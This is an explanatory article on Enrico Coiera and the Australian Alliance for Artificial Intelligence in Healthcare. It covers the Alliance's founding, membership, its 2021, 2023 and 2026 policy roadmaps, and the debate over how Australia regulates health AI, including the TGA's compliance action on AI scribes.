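# Enrico Coiera and the Australian Alliance for Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare

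## How the Alliance was founded, who belongs to it and what it is for

The Australian Alliance for Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare (AAAiH), or the Alliance, is a network of universities, companies, health services, government bodies and consumer groups. It is based at Macquarie University in Sydney. Enrico Coiera, the university's professor of medical informatics (the study of how clinicians and patients use information and computers), founded and leads it. The Alliance wants Australian health care to adopt AI sooner and governments to make that safe. It has no legal powers, so it does research, brings organisations together and lobbies, chiefly through the national policy roadmaps it published in 2021, 2023 and 2026.

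Coiera took a medical degree at the University of Sydney in 1984 and a PhD in computer science, on AI, at the University of New South Wales in 1990, according to CRE in Digital Health's *Professor Enrico Coiera*. He then spent ten years at Hewlett-Packard's research laboratories in Bristol, England, where he led health technology projects. In 2000 he co-founded the Centre for Health Informatics, which he directs and which is now part of Macquarie University's Australian Institute of Health Innovation. Much of his research concerns decision support, software that helps clinicians choose a test or a treatment. The American College of Medical Informatics later made him its first Distinguished Fellow from outside the United States, as Macquarie University announced in *Enrico Coiera honoured for global AI leadership*.

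### Who oversees AI in Australian health care

No single body oversees AI in Australian healthcare. The Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), the national regulator of medicines and medical devices, has the clearest legal role. It regulates software with a medical purpose, known as software as a medical device, under the same scheme as physical devices. The scheme covers a program that examines scans for signs of cancer, whether or not it contains AI, but not one that only manages a clinic's rosters.

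Generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, fits the scheme badly. A general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT can summarise a patient's history or suggest a diagnosis, but because its maker does not offer it as a medical product, clinicians can use it for medical work without the TGA scrutinising it. In *A National Policy Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2023), the Australian Alliance for AI in Healthcare calls this a "grey zone". It also complains that the rules date from a time when a device did one predictable thing and a regulator could certify it once, whereas some AI systems change after they go on sale.

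Other bodies oversee the places and people that use the software. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care (the Commission) sets the standards that hospitals and other services must meet for accreditation. The Australian Digital Health Agency is responsible for national digital health systems. Ahpra, the national regulator of health professionals, tells clinicians what it expects of them. The states run the public hospitals.

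All of them have begun to deal with AI. The Alliance's third roadmap, *Don't Walk. Run* (Coiera, Magrabi and colleagues, 2026), lists what changed after 2023: the TGA set up a technical reference group on AI and gave advice on generative AI, the Commission issued guidelines for hospitals, and the Digital Health Agency formed an expert advisory group. New South Wales created an AI taskforce for its public health system, and Victoria published an advisory on unregulated AI in its own. The federal health department also finished a review of the relevant legislation. One of the Alliance's main disagreements with present policy is over whether these separate efforts need a national body above them.

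### When it began, and who began it

Accounts of when the Alliance was founded differ by about a year. *AAIP joins the Australian Alliance for Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2019), published by the University of York, a partner, gives late 2017. The Alliance's 2023 roadmap and current web page give 2018. *How do we do no harm with AI in health care?*, an opinion piece in Hospital + Healthcare written from inside the Alliance after the 2021 roadmap, gives late 2018.

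A trade journalist wrote in The Medical Republic's *The deadly perils of not investing in medical AI* that Coiera had been working to establish the Alliance for the previous 18 months. Macquarie University's listing of the article (2019) dates it to 8 July 2019, so the work would have begun around the start of 2018.

Most likely, Coiera began recruiting partners at about that time and the Alliance took shape during 2018. "Late 2018" may refer to a public launch. Macquarie University's *International AI Alliance launched* puts the membership at more than 50 organisations, and the Australian Institute of Health Innovation's *2019 Annual Report* records growth from 50 during 2019. But the launch announcement is undated, so linking "late 2018" to the launch is a guess. The safest year to give is 2018.

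The National Health and Medical Research Council (NHMRC), the federal agency that funds medical research, also dates the Alliance's founding to 2018. According to the NHMRC (2025), partnerships formed in the Centre of Research Excellence in Digital Health, which it funded, "facilitated" the Alliance. Coiera led this $2.5 million centre, which ran from 1 January 2018 to the end of 2022, according to Macquarie University's *Centre of Research Excellence in Digital Health (CREDiH)*. It brought together researchers from Macquarie, several other universities and CSIRO, the national science agency, to study the safety of digital health systems, the analysis of clinical data and digital health for consumers. The centre also gave governments and health services quick advice on policy questions and trained specialists in health informatics. The Alliance would later do similar work on a larger scale.

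The NHMRC had reason to speak well of its own grant, and "facilitated" does not mean that the grant paid for the Alliance. If York's date of late 2017 is right, Coiera had started on the Alliance slightly before the Centre opened. The order matters little, though, because the Centre continued the work of an earlier e-health centre that Coiera had directed from 2011 to 2017, and many of the working relationships were probably older than either the new Centre or the Alliance.

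Macquarie University names three founding members of the Alliance: Coiera, Karin Verspoor, dean of computing technologies at RMIT University in Melbourne, and David Hansen of CSIRO's Australian e-Health Research Centre. All three were chief investigators in the Centre of Research Excellence in Digital Health, as was Farah Magrabi, a Macquarie professor who studies how digital systems in health care fail and harm patients. When the 2021 roadmap came out, the centre described the Alliance as led by these four. Verspoor, speaking to BioSpectrum Asia about the roadmap work, named Coiera, Hansen and herself. However broad its membership, the Alliance has been led by a small group of academic and government researchers who already worked together.

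### How many members, and what membership means

The Alliance's reported size has roughly tripled. It went from more than 50 organisations at the launch to more than 90 in November 2019, according to York. The Alliance claimed over 100 in its 2023 roadmap and around 150 in July 2026. Nearly all these figures come from the Alliance, its host university or a partner, and no outsider appears to have checked them.

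The kind of organisation counted has also varied. The Institute's annual report for 2019 refers to "member organisations", York refers to both "partners" and "stakeholder organisations", and The Medical Republic reported 52 "formal partners" in July 2019. York's figure only four months later was 90. The Alliance may have grown very fast in the second half of the year, or the larger number may include organisations with looser ties. Since 2023 the Alliance has used the phrase "partners and stakeholders" without saying how many there are of each. A partner has presumably agreed to something, while a stakeholder may only have an interest in the subject or have come to a meeting.

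So the figure of 150 is good evidence of the Alliance's reach, but it does not show how many organisations have formally joined, pay a fee, have a vote or endorse what the Alliance asks for. This matters a good deal for government members, because a health department can take part in the Alliance's discussions without agreeing to the policies that the Alliance then urges on it.

The best public glimpse of who belongs is an old one. The Medical Republic's 52 partners included:

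- five state health departments
- Google Health, Amazon, IBM, Oracle and the consulting firm Accenture
- many of the major Australian universities
- professional bodies, among them the Royal Australian College of General Practitioners

The article also mentioned partnerships with Stanford University and the universities of Oxford, Toronto, Michigan and Liverpool. Several of the companies involved sell AI, and health departments are among the likely buyers. The Alliance's website has no member list, so it is unclear whether all of them still take part.

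The Alliance's website does not carry a constitution, voting rules or a statement of funding. It names Coiera as project lead and Pippa Dorricott as executive officer. An introduction to Coiera's opinion piece *AI in healthcare has a PR problem* describes the Alliance as run by leaders in industry, academia and "forward-thinking health services", but does not say who chose them. In a set of slides, *A National Policy Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, Magrabi (2025) calls the Alliance a "peak body", the Australian term for an organisation that represents a whole sector or profession to government. Peak bodies usually draw their standing from members who can choose and remove the leaders. The Alliance may work that way too, but its website does not show whether it does.

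The Alliance's known funding is for particular pieces of work. Macquarie, RMIT, CSIRO's e-health centre and the Digital Health Cooperative Research Centre (CRC), which pairs researchers with industry and health services, backed both the 2023 and 2026 roadmaps. The Australasian Institute of Digital Health, a professional association, also backed the 2023 roadmap. Digital Health CRC's *Ensuring AI Implementation in healthcare is safe and effective* lists a project led by the Alliance that began on 1 July 2025. Its planned results include an updated roadmap. The listing does not include the amount of funding.

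### One member's part: the York programme

In October 2019 the Assuring Autonomy International Programme at the University of York joined the Alliance. The programme was a £12 million partnership between the university and Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British charity concerned with engineering safety. It worked on assurance, which means building up evidence that a robot or other autonomous system is safe enough for a particular use. It also trained people in assurance, supported trials in industry and compiled an online guide for developers and regulators.

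The York programme was to support the Alliance's work on safety, quality and ethics, with Ibrahim Habli, a senior lecturer there, leading the partnership. Coiera wanted the methods that engineers had developed for safety-critical software, where a fault can injure or kill. In return, the Alliance could offer York working examples from health care, which Coiera hoped would add to the evidence on how to assure and regulate AI in other fields too.

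Magrabi linked the two bodies directly, as co-chair of the Alliance's working group on safety, quality and ethics and a fellow of the York programme, according to AIMed's *Farah Magrabi*. York's membership meant lending expertise to a working group and getting research material and contacts in return. York mentioned no fee, vote or board seat. It was describing a plan a month after joining, so its announcement doesn't show how much joint work followed. The York programme has since become the Centre for Assuring Autonomy, still in partnership with Lloyd's Register Foundation, according to the foundation's page *Centre for Assuring Autonomy*.

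### What the Alliance set out to do

At the launch, Macquarie said the Alliance's purpose was to support and speed up the adoption of AI in Australian health services through research, by building a national workforce and by ensuring that the AI was safe and ethical. The Medical Republic listed much the same early goals, plus a community that would pool its resources and keep close ties with groups abroad.

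The Alliance was at least as interested in getting AI to work in clinics as in inventing it. About 100 members attended its second national workshop, in Sydney on 21 August 2019, where Coiera told them, "We are not designing algorithms. We are designing human-machine systems". Macquarie University's *Setting the agenda for AI in Healthcare* (2019) records the remark. A program can read an image correctly and still do harm if a hurried doctor misreads its output or trusts it too much. Researchers at the Centre of Research Excellence later found something similar when they reviewed six years of American safety reports on devices that use machine learning. Coiera told the NHMRC that the findings pointed to a need for wider safety measures, especially for how people use the devices.

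In 2019 Coiera told a meeting of the Medical Software Industry Association that Australia was unlikely ever to be a hub for serious medical AI development, given the strength of Google, Apple and Amazon. He thought it could instead be an ideal testing ground for overseas investors, much as it already was for clinical drug trials. By 2026 the emphasis had changed considerably, and the Alliance was asking for Australian capability to build and run large-scale AI.

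Coiera and the Alliance have continued to urge both speed and caution. In the same 2019 talk, Coiera warned that Australia might organise itself too slowly and miss the benefits, or suffer medical AI failures because of poor governance and education. In 2023 the Alliance wanted clinicians warned urgently about untested generative AI and local companies given incentives. Despite its title, the 2026 roadmap calls for "orderly but energetic" adoption and for immediate spending on post-market surveillance, which means watching for harm once a product is in routine use.

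These aims can support each other. The Medical Republic's reporter thought that the failure of IBM's Watson to live up to its promise in cancer care had helped to leave many in the sector unsure about medical AI in general. If so, checks that catch weak products early should make later adoption easier. But the aims also conflict, because good evidence takes a while to gather, and Coiera and colleagues concede in the 2026 roadmap that the industry is growing far faster than Australia's ability to ensure that its products are safe and effective. The companies in the Alliance have an obvious interest in faster adoption. On the cost of regulation, at least, the Alliance has tried to serve both aims by asking the government to help local firms pay for compliance.

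## The three national roadmaps and how they were made

The Alliance has three times turned the wishes of a varied membership into one set of demands. Each time, it consulted organisations through a different mix of surveys, workshops and interviews, a few authors wrote the recommendations, and Coiera launched them publicly.

### The 2021 roadmap

Before the first roadmap, Coiera asked why Australia still had no national plan for AI in health care when England had set aside more than £1 billion, including £250 million for a national AI laboratory. He said in Macquarie University's *Charting Australia's healthcare journey into the age of artificial intelligence* that he hoped making a roadmap would start a national conversation and persuade government to invest in a strategy.

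The Alliance first chose eight priority areas. It then opened a survey to any interested person or organisation, according to Macquarie University's *AI and Healthcare* (2021). Respondents had until 19 August 2021 to comment on the areas and suggest others.

On 1 December 2021, Coiera launched the roadmap, which has 24 recommendations in eight areas. According to CRE in Digital Health, respondents cared most that AI be safe for patients and be developed and used ethically. They also worried about privacy and wanted national leadership, a better-prepared workforce, engaged consumers, help with adoption and a stronger local industry. These answers closely match the Alliance's own list, which adds only research, so the survey probably did more to rank the Alliance's priorities than to create them.

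It is unclear how many took part. The launch notice gives the number as 152 "stakeholder organisations and key individuals", but in the 2023 roadmap the Alliance describes a survey of 180 stakeholder organisations. The larger figure might include late replies, or organisations that the Alliance approached but that never replied. The figure of 152 is safer because it dates from the launch and refers to responses that the Alliance analysed. It includes individuals, so fewer than 152 organisations must have taken part.

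A reference in Hospital + Healthcare credits the 2021 roadmap to only two authors, Coiera and J. Waldie. The Alliance's website now offers the 2023 and 2026 roadmaps for download, but not the 2021 one.

### The 2023 roadmap

The first roadmap came out in the middle of the COVID-19 pandemic, when the health system had more urgent problems. Generative AI then spread quickly, and the Alliance decided to start again after less than two years.

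The main event this time was a workshop at Macquarie University on 15 August 2023, led by Norman Swan, a doctor and broadcaster. Officials from the federal industry department and from federal, state and territory health departments attended, along with regulators and other interested bodies, according to Macquarie University's *Call for responsible use of AI in healthcare*. The Alliance later said that more than 30 peak organisations attended. It also mentions further community consultation that year, but gives no numbers.

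The workshop covered the safety and governance of AI, support for an Australian industry, and the skills of health workers and consumers. Verspoor raised the legal risk of sending patient data to a language model run by a foreign company. Hansen argued that AI can perform very differently from one clinic to another, so health services would need to adjust it locally. He said accreditation would have to cover how they made those adjustments. Annette Schmiede, chief executive of the Digital Health CRC, asked for a national strategy, access to clinical data for developers, and help bringing local products to market.

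Most of these points appear in the final recommendations in some form, as might be expected given that all three speakers came from institutions that supported the workshop. It is harder to tell what the other participants changed, because the Alliance has not published the draft they discussed or a record of the discussion.

Coiera launched the roadmap fourteen weeks later, on 22 November, at a Melbourne conference run by the Australasian Institute of Digital Health, one of the roadmap's backers. Commenting under the news report by McDonald (2023), in *AI.Care 2023*, Schmiede praised the breadth of the group behind the recommendations. Another reader asked why the Alliance had limited itself to AI, when poorly built or badly installed software of every kind had caused trouble in clinics for decades. The question is fair, since several of the recommendations, such as better incident reporting,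 would be useful for ordinary software too.

The new roadmap was shorter, with 16 recommendations in five areas. Magrabi later explained that the Alliance wanted priorities that were achievable in the short term and used existing organisations where possible. In a November 2024 talk, reported in The Medical Republic's *AI in health*, Coiera called them "low-hanging fruits" and added that much else needed to happen.

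### The 2026 roadmap

The third roadmap came out of the Alliance's 2025 project with the Digital Health CRC. The project's wider purpose was to find out why health services struggle to put AI into use and to agree on better ways of doing it. Digital Health CRC lists "building consensus", an updated roadmap and a campaign to spread it among the project's aims, so the organisers had decided to produce a new roadmap before they consulted anyone about its contents.

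*Don't Walk. Run. AI in healthcare* (Coiera, Magrabi and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage process. In late 2025, over 96 organisations answered a survey on priorities. The team then drafted recommendations and tested them in focus groups and interviews with 38 people from 20 peak bodies and government agencies. In principle, this second stage improved on the 2021 process because people could object to specific proposals, not just rank broad topics.

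Press coverage gives slightly different figures. The Medical Republic's *Australia risks becoming 'hostage to geopolitics' over healthcare AI* reports around 90 detailed questionnaires and about 20 focus groups and interviews. The figure of 90 may be rounded, or a few organisations may have sent only brief answers. The figure of 20 is consistent with the roadmap if each of the 20 bodies had its own session, with about two people in each. Macquarie University's *Roadmap proposes AI 'front door' to healthcare* refers to "more than 96 organisations and 20 peak bodies and government agencies", which could suggest 116 separate participants, although some of the 20 may well have answered the survey too.

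Coiera and Schmiede presented the roadmap at an online launch on 22 July 2026. It has 28 recommendations in eight areas.

### What the consultations can show

The three exercises are decent evidence of what organisations already interested in health AI want from government. The Alliance heard from many of them in 2021 and 2026, and the 2023 workshop brought officials and industry together.

People who answer an open survey on AI policy tend to have the time, the knowledge or a financial interest, so their replies are not evidence of public opinion. A consumer organisation can report its members' worries, but a poll of patients might give a different answer. It is also unclear how the Alliance weighed replies, for example whether a small software company's counted as much as a state health department's.

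A survey also cannot show that a measure works. Many organisations may agree that hospitals need a certain kind of training, but the training may still fail to prevent errors. In his 2024 talk, Coiera made a similar point about digital scribes, which are programs that listen to a consultation and draft the clinician's notes. Doctors were already adopting them widely, but he said there were no compelling studies of them, one way or the other.

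The Alliance has published little that outsiders could use to check its conclusions. Neither the 2023 nor the 2026 roadmap includes the survey questions, a response rate or a breakdown of the answers. A response rate would have meant little for the open survey of 2021, because nobody can count everyone who might have replied, but it would be useful for 2026. If all 96 organisations belonged to the Alliance, about a third of its roughly 150 partners and stakeholders did not respond, but Coiera and colleagues do not say whether they did belong.

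The 2026 roadmap also records no objections to its 28 recommendations. Given how varied the membership is, this probably reflects some private negotiation. The roadmap mentions a view "in some quarters" that Australia can simply adopt the best foreign AI, but rejects it at once. It does not identify who holds this view or state whether any of them took part in the consultation. A list of the proposals that the focus groups rejected or changed would be more informative than another count of participants.

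### How the priorities changed

The 2021 and 2026 roadmaps each have eight priority areas, but the two lists differ. The first column below shows the areas that the Alliance included in its 2021 survey.

| 2021 | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Governance and leadership | No separate area | Leadership |
| Safety, quality and ethics | Safety, quality, ethics and security | Governance for safety, quality, ethics and security |
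| Privacy and security | Joined with safety | Joined with safety |
| Adoption | No separate area | Accelerating adoption |
| No separate area | Part of research | Sovereign capabilities |
| Workforce | Workforce | Workforce |
| Consumers | Consumers | Consumers |
| Industry | Industry | Industry |
| Research and development | Research | Research and development |

In 2023 the Alliance covered leadership only as a proposal for a national council, within the safety recommendations, and gave adoption no section of its own. Both had their own sections again in 2026. Coiera and colleagues explain this in general terms, saying that Australia still had no coordinated national approach and that the technology was changing faster than ever. They also list what governments and professions had achieved since 2023, but do not say what happened to each of the 16 earlier recommendations. Coiera graded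 progress area by area in a 2024 talk, which helps fill that gap.

### Workforce

In 2023 the Alliance concentrated on how individual clinicians should behave. It asked for a shared code of conduct on AI, and for expert help to be given to professional bodies that wanted to write their own. The radiologists' college already had standards for AI, but the Alliance thought other colleges might lack the expertise. It pointed to the code that 12 national boards of health professions share through Ahpra as a possible model. It left open whether AI should be added to codes like that one or needed a separate code.

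A year later Coiera considered the shared code done. "AHPRA actually did this, they listened," he said, according to The Medical Republic. The 2026 roadmap makes a more modest claim, that Ahpra gave health professionals specific advice on their obligations when they use AI. This advice covers how existing duties apply, which is less than a new code, and Ahpra may have had its own reasons for giving it. Bodies representing general practitioners, radiologists, physiotherapists and nurses also produced guidance, much of it about digital scribes. Magrabi's 2025 slides set out the sort of principles involved: clinicians, not the manufacturer, are responsible for safe care, and they should understand a tool well enough to use it safely and tell patients about it.

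With guidance in place, the Alliance moved on to training and management. The 2026 roadmap contains three requests:

- standards for how health services govern AI should include staff training
- clinical courses should teach safe use of AI
- a national programme should train Chief AI Officers

The last of these would train new executives, and retrain existing ones such as chief information officers, to buy, oversee and introduce AI in health services. Coiera and colleagues note elsewhere in the roadmap that some services lack the expertise to choose a product that suits their patients, staff and computer systems. They do not say what the programme would cost or how many places it would have, and they give no evidence that hospitals with such an officer do better.

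The case for clinical training is more developed. *Don't walk. Run. Australia urged to accelerate AI in healthcare* (Coiera, 2026) gives automation bias as the main concern, where a clinician agrees with an unsafe recommendation because a computer made it. Clinicians who rely on AI may also lose the ability to reason through a diagnosis, and students may never acquire it. The roadmap adds a less obvious problem in breast screening. If AI removes the clearly normal images, the remaining ones will contain a higher proportion of disease, so staff will have fewer images to read but perhaps more stress. Writing notes can also help a doctor think a case through, and an AI scribe removes that step. These are plausible reasons to train people, though better training may not be enough if the problem is a badly designed workflow.

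### Consumer education

The 2023 roadmap made three recommendations for consumers. The Alliance wanted a national programme, designed with the public, to teach people about the benefits and risks of AI. It wanted Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander communities to have a way to collect health data for AI under their own control. It also wanted codes of conduct and professional training to give clinicians a role in educating patients. In November 2024 Coiera had "no outcomes to report" on any of them, although the Consumers Health Forum of Australia, a national consumer body, had made similar proposals to a Senate committee.

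In 2023 the Alliance thought of consumer health AI mostly as phone apps, such as symptom checkers. By 2026 many people were asking a general chatbot about their health before they contacted a doctor. Coiera and colleagues give the example of an Australian parent who looks up vaccinations and gets the American schedule, which differs from the Australian one. They doubt that regulators can easily enforce rules against misinformation from commercial chatbots, so they want people to learn to recognise it.

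The purpose of public education changed accordingly. The 2023 programme was meant to "increase public trust and confidence in AI". The campaign proposed in 2026 would build trust in health care organisations and counter false information from publicly available AI. The Alliance suggests that 1800 Medicare, a national health helpline, might lead the campaign with clinical peak bodies, and that it should run for a long time because new misuses will keep appearing. The roadmap also includes material tailored to different age groups and communities, services for disadvantaged people and an AI entry point to public services.

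The proposal on Indigenous data no longer has its own recommendation. Its principles now appear in the sections on governance and sovereign capability, where they apply to more kinds of data but include nothing as specific as the collection proposed in 2023. Coiera and colleagues do not explain the change.

### Local industry

The industry section shrank the most, from five recommendations in 2023 to two in 2026, though some of the old ones moved to other sections. Guidance on what health services should buy, with a preference for local firms where possible, is now in the adoption section, and developers' access to data is in the section on sovereign capability.

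In 2023 the Alliance also asked for a National AI Capability Centre in Healthcare to advise small companies on regulation, help them find a route to public funding for their products and give them access to local data for testing. The federal government then funded four centres to help businesses adopt AI, but none specifically for health care. The 2026 roadmap calls this unfortunate but does not repeat the request.

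The Alliance also softened its request for money. In 2023 it suggested grants for promising products and extending the research and development tax incentive to the cost of meeting regulations. In 2026 it asked for a business case for financial incentives rather than the incentives themselves. The other 2026 recommendation is a plan setting out which data and technical standards health AI must meet, so that companies know what to build for.

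Both roadmaps make the same argument for subsidy, that small firms struggle with the cost of approval while large foreign competitors can absorb it. They support this with an American estimate that regulation can account for more than 75% of a product's development costs. The estimate comes from a 2010 study of medical technology in general, so it is weak evidence about the costs of an Australian software company today. A business case would at least require someone to work out the Australian figure.

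## Who should oversee AI in health care, and how fast it should be adopted

The Alliance's most persistent demand is for national leadership on AI in health care. Several agencies share responsibility for overseeing it, and McDonald reported in 2023 that Coiera called a co-ordinated approach "the only way" to protect patients.

Incident reporting is the best example of the problem. According to Coiera and colleagues, each state collects reports of patient safety incidents in its own way, general practice and other primary care have no formal system, and manufacturers report faults in their devices to the TGA. If one AI tool made the same mistake in a Sydney hospital, a Perth hospital and a Hobart clinic, quite possibly nobody would see all three reports. Coiera and colleagues also complain that governments keep setting up parallel committees, which duplicate some work and leave other work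 undone.

The Alliance also argues that general-purpose chatbots escape device regulation and that one-time approval does not suit systems that change. The TGA accepts some of this. Its *Clarifying and strengthening the regulation of Medical Device Software including Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that people can easily use a product for purposes its developer never intended, and that the regulator may have no jurisdiction over software on overseas servers. The agency wants to review the meaning of "supply" in its 1989 Act. So the gaps are real, but a regulator could close some of them without a new national body.

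### An AI scribe, from sale to daily use

In November 2026 Canberra Health Services chose MedTalk AI, a scribe made by the local company Faz Australia. *Canberra health service pilots Australian built AI scribe* (MacAndrew, 2026) reports that the scribe requires the patient's consent and drafts notes, referral letters and care plans. A clinician must review and approve each note. The scribe does not diagnose, triage or recommend treatment.

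That limit determines whether the TGA regulates a scribe. A scribe that only writes up what happened is not a medical device, but if it suggests a diagnosis or treatment that the clinician did not mention, it is a device and the maker must enter it on the Australian Register of Therapeutic Goods before selling it. The TGA considers how a reasonable user would use the product as well as how the maker describes it. The registration requirement also applies when a company adds a device function to an existing scribe, according to the TGA's *Digital Scribes*.

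Many AI scribes seem to do enough to count as medical devices. Users told the TGA during its 2024 review that scribes frequently proposed diagnoses or treatments of their own. In August 2026 Tracey Duffy, who heads the TGA's product quality division, said the agency was moving to compliance action after a year of discussions with vendors. The Medical Republic's *TGA flags compliance action on AI scribes as review finds safety concerns* (2026) quotes her as finding "scope creep" and poor monitoring. Yesil (2026), in *AI Scribes Facing Strict Medical Device Rules*, reports that the TGA examined 12 products, that eight had functions that made them devices, and that no supplier had registered one. Yesil's account is brief and second-hand, so these figures are less certain than the move to compliance action.

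Vendors don't all agree about where the line falls. In Rheumatology Republic's *Vendors want AI scribe clarity, welcome TGA review*, one said that a scribe offering treatment options "is not actually deciding an outcome for you". But a list of options can easily steer a busy doctor, and Duffy's concerns included AI that influences clinicians' decisions. The same vendor wanted clearer guidelines, which is fair if companies are to face penalties.

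The Alliance would put an AI scribe through several checks. In its 2023 roadmap, it wanted vendors to give regulators rigorous evidence that a product works in real settings, including for patients unlike those whose data trained it. For a scribe, this might mean tests with strong accents, interpreters and noisy wards. But the TGA would not see that evidence if the scribe did not meet the definition of a medical device.

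By 2026 the Alliance expected less from testing before sale. Coiera and colleagues now think the safety of generative AI will depend more on monitoring it in use than the safety of other AI does. This is sensible, since no trial can cover everything people say to their doctors, but it also means some faults will be found only after they have affected patients.

The health service would next check the scribe with its own patients, staff and computer systems. This can be hard because, the TGA found, some developers expected health services to verify a product's output but restricted information about the data used to train it. A large hospital might be able to insist on getting this information, but a clinic with three doctors probably could not.

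The Alliance wants outside accreditors to use the Commission's existing scheme to examine how each service buys, tests and monitors AI. The Commission issued guidance for hospitals, but Coiera told an audience in November 2024 that it had "no accreditation requirement behind it", according to The Medical Republic. The 2026 roadmap repeats the request for accreditation.

Once the scribe was in use, staff would report its errors to regulators, and the service would track how patients fared. Coiera and colleagues also expect that generative AI will soon need real-time monitoring of patient records and electronic prescriptions. They ask the TGA, the Commission and the Digital Health Agency to work out together who would do this. The scheme looks weakest in general practice, where scribes have spread fastest and doctors have no formal way to report incidents. They also leave open whether a clinic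 may turn away a patient who refuses the use of a scribe.

### From a council to an expert group

In 2023 the Alliance proposed a National AI in Healthcare Council to co-ordinate the bodies that already had responsibilities for AI. Government would have led it, probably through the federal health department. Its members would have included federal, state and territory health departments, the industry department, the TGA, the Commission and the Digital Health Agency. Consumers, professions, industry and the national body for Aboriginal community-controlled health services would also have had seats.

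A year later the council did not exist. Coiera was pleased that the federal government was at least co-ordinating its own departments, but still wanted the states to join in.

The 2026 roadmap replaces the council with two proposals. Government would write a funded national strategy for AI in health care, and a National Health AI Expert Group would advise it on policy and regulation. Coiera and colleagues prefer an expert group because the technology changes quickly and government advisory bodies tend to be slow. They want the group to include consumers, Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people, industry, health services, academics and the main agencies. A separate consumer panel might give it input.

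An expert group would be easier to set up than a council of nine governments, and it could respond faster to a new product. But it would be weaker, because it could only recommend changes to health departments' reporting systems, whereas departments on a council could have agreed to make those changes themselves. The list of proposed members does not mention state health departments, although the states run the public hospitals. The strategy, which does not yet exist, would therefore have to deal with the difficult work of co-ordination.

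A new expert group could also add to the clutter, because the Digital Health Agency and the TGA already have expert groups on AI. Coiera and colleagues do not explain how the new group would relate to these existing ones.

### The case for existing regulators

The federal government has taken a different approach. Its National AI Plan of December 2025 leaves each regulator responsible for AI in its own field and adds an AI Safety Institute to test advanced systems and advise the regulators. *Keep Australians safe*, the part of the plan on regulation by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, explains that most Australian laws apply whatever technology a business uses, and that regulators already know their sectors, so they are "best placed" to judge how AI is used there. The Australian Government (2026) said in a reply to a Senate committee that the institute will not regulate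 anything. The institute has $29.8 million in funding over four years.

Coiera objects that whole-of-government rules are unlikely to deal with the many problems peculiar to health care. But under the plan, the TGA, the Commission and Ahpra, which all specialise in health, keep their roles. If a new body took over some of their work, or stood above them, it might become less clear who was answerable when a tool harmed someone. Companies also benefit from having the same privacy and consumer rules in every industry. In a review of consumer law, the Treasury (2025) concluded that the competition and consumer regulator had the tools it needed to manage risks from AI products.

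The TGA's handling of AI scribes also supports the government's position. The agency heard about the problem, spent a year talking to vendors and then moved to enforcement under existing law, without a national council. Duffy said the agency planned refinements but no new legislation.

But enforcement was not quick. Industry surveys suggested in 2025 that nearly half of Australian doctors used AI scribes or planned to, according to an expert quoted in Information Age's *TGA stepping up regulation of AI scribes in healthcare*. Enforcement began the following year, and it does not cover scribes that only take notes.

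The Australian Department of Health's *Safe and Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2025) examines the remaining gaps in the laws behind Medicare, subsidised medicines, private health insurance, electronic records and aged care, but doesn't cover the Therapeutic Goods Administration's legislation. The department concluded that the laws it reviewed are "largely able to accommodate AI" and need only minor amendments. For example, some offences apply only when a person discloses confidential information, so they might not cover disclosure by an AI system.

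The department also reported a need for national policy leadership on health AI and for more specific guidance than the general advice available to business. Over 70% of those who answered the question wanted a dedicated Australian body to oversee AI in health care, though they disagreed about what it should do.

This support is less independent than it appears. The department received only 69 formal submissions, including some from the Alliance, the Digital Health CRC and RMIT. Professional colleges, the Australian Medical Association, the Consumers Health Forum and software companies also responded, but the department does not break down the 70% by type of respondent. It also did not recommend creating such a body.

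The health department named scribes and some wearable devices as products outside the TGA's authority, and suggested that economy-wide "guardrails" could cover them. These were mandatory requirements that the industry department had proposed for AI in high-risk settings, and the health department hoped they would include checks before and after sale. In its December 2025 plan, the government decided not to impose them, as the law firm MinterEllison's *Australia introduces a national AI plan* explains. The government has therefore acknowledged a gap in the regulation of AI in health care and then abandoned its preferred way of filling it. That is a stronger argument for the Alliance's position than the survey of submissions, though a narrow rule for scribes might fix the problem as well as a national strategy would.

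### The Office of AI

The government centralised its AI policy further a week before the 2026 roadmap came out, opening the Office of AI in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet on 15 July 2026. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese wanted to get beyond an "issue-by-issue, sector-by-sector" approach, according to ChannelNews' *Albanese Unveils ‘World-First’ AI Office With New Rules For Data Centres*. A strategy for health alone seems to be an example of that approach.

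In practice the two may not conflict, because the office's first tasks do not cover how hospitals choose or monitor AI scribes. Those tasks are to set energy and water rules for large data centres and to protect copyright holders whose work companies want to use to train AI, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI*. Albanese, Ayres and Charlton announced in *AI in Australia's interests* that the government expects to legislate these standards in early 2027.

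Ministers followed with a list of AI safety priorities for consumers. Fraser, a legal academic at Queensland University of Technology, lists five:

- a digital duty of care
- privacy reform
- safety at work
- consumer risks such as surveillance pricing
- automated decisions by government

None is specific to health, though a duty of care on digital services might apply to chatbots that give medical advice.

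Coiera wants the health department to be responsible for the national strategy and to work with the new office, according to The Medical Republic. Schmiede agreed about the department, but thought engaging industry and researchers would matter as much as which agency was formally in charge. The health department's web page *Artificial intelligence (AI) in health care* describes its policy as "aligning" with the whole-of-economy approach that the industry department leads, so taking responsibility for a separate strategy would be a considerable change.

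### The missed target, and how much the roadmaps influenced

In 2023 the Alliance made it its mission to secure "a fully funded national plan by 2025" for an AI-enabled health system, but it did not get one. Coiera and colleagues write in the 2026 roadmap that there is "still no co-ordinated national approach" to the safe and effective use of AI in health care. They also describe the old goal more modestly, as a wish to "seed the creation" of a plan by the end of 2025. The government published a national AI plan in December 2025, but it was for the whole economy. The Alliance's first recommendation in 2026 is again a health strategy, without a deadline.

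Coiera and colleagues contrast this with a list of organisations that "stepped up" to the 2023 recommendations. Besides the work by regulators, states and professions, the list includes the AI Safety Institute and a voluntary AI governance code from two industry associations, one for medical software and one for medical technology. "Stepped up" implies that these bodies were responding to the roadmap, but for most of them there is little evidence of that.

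If the Alliance influenced government policy, it most likely did so through the health department. The department reported that its work on AI "considers" the Alliance's roadmap, and during the 2024 consultation it ran a public webinar with the Alliance, according to GovInsider's *Australia seeks public feedback on safe and responsible AI in health*. The Alliance clearly had access to officials, who had seen its ideas when they wrote about national leadership and incentives for industry. But those officials were also reading dozens of other submissions, and the review was part of a budget programme that also covered consumer and copyright law.

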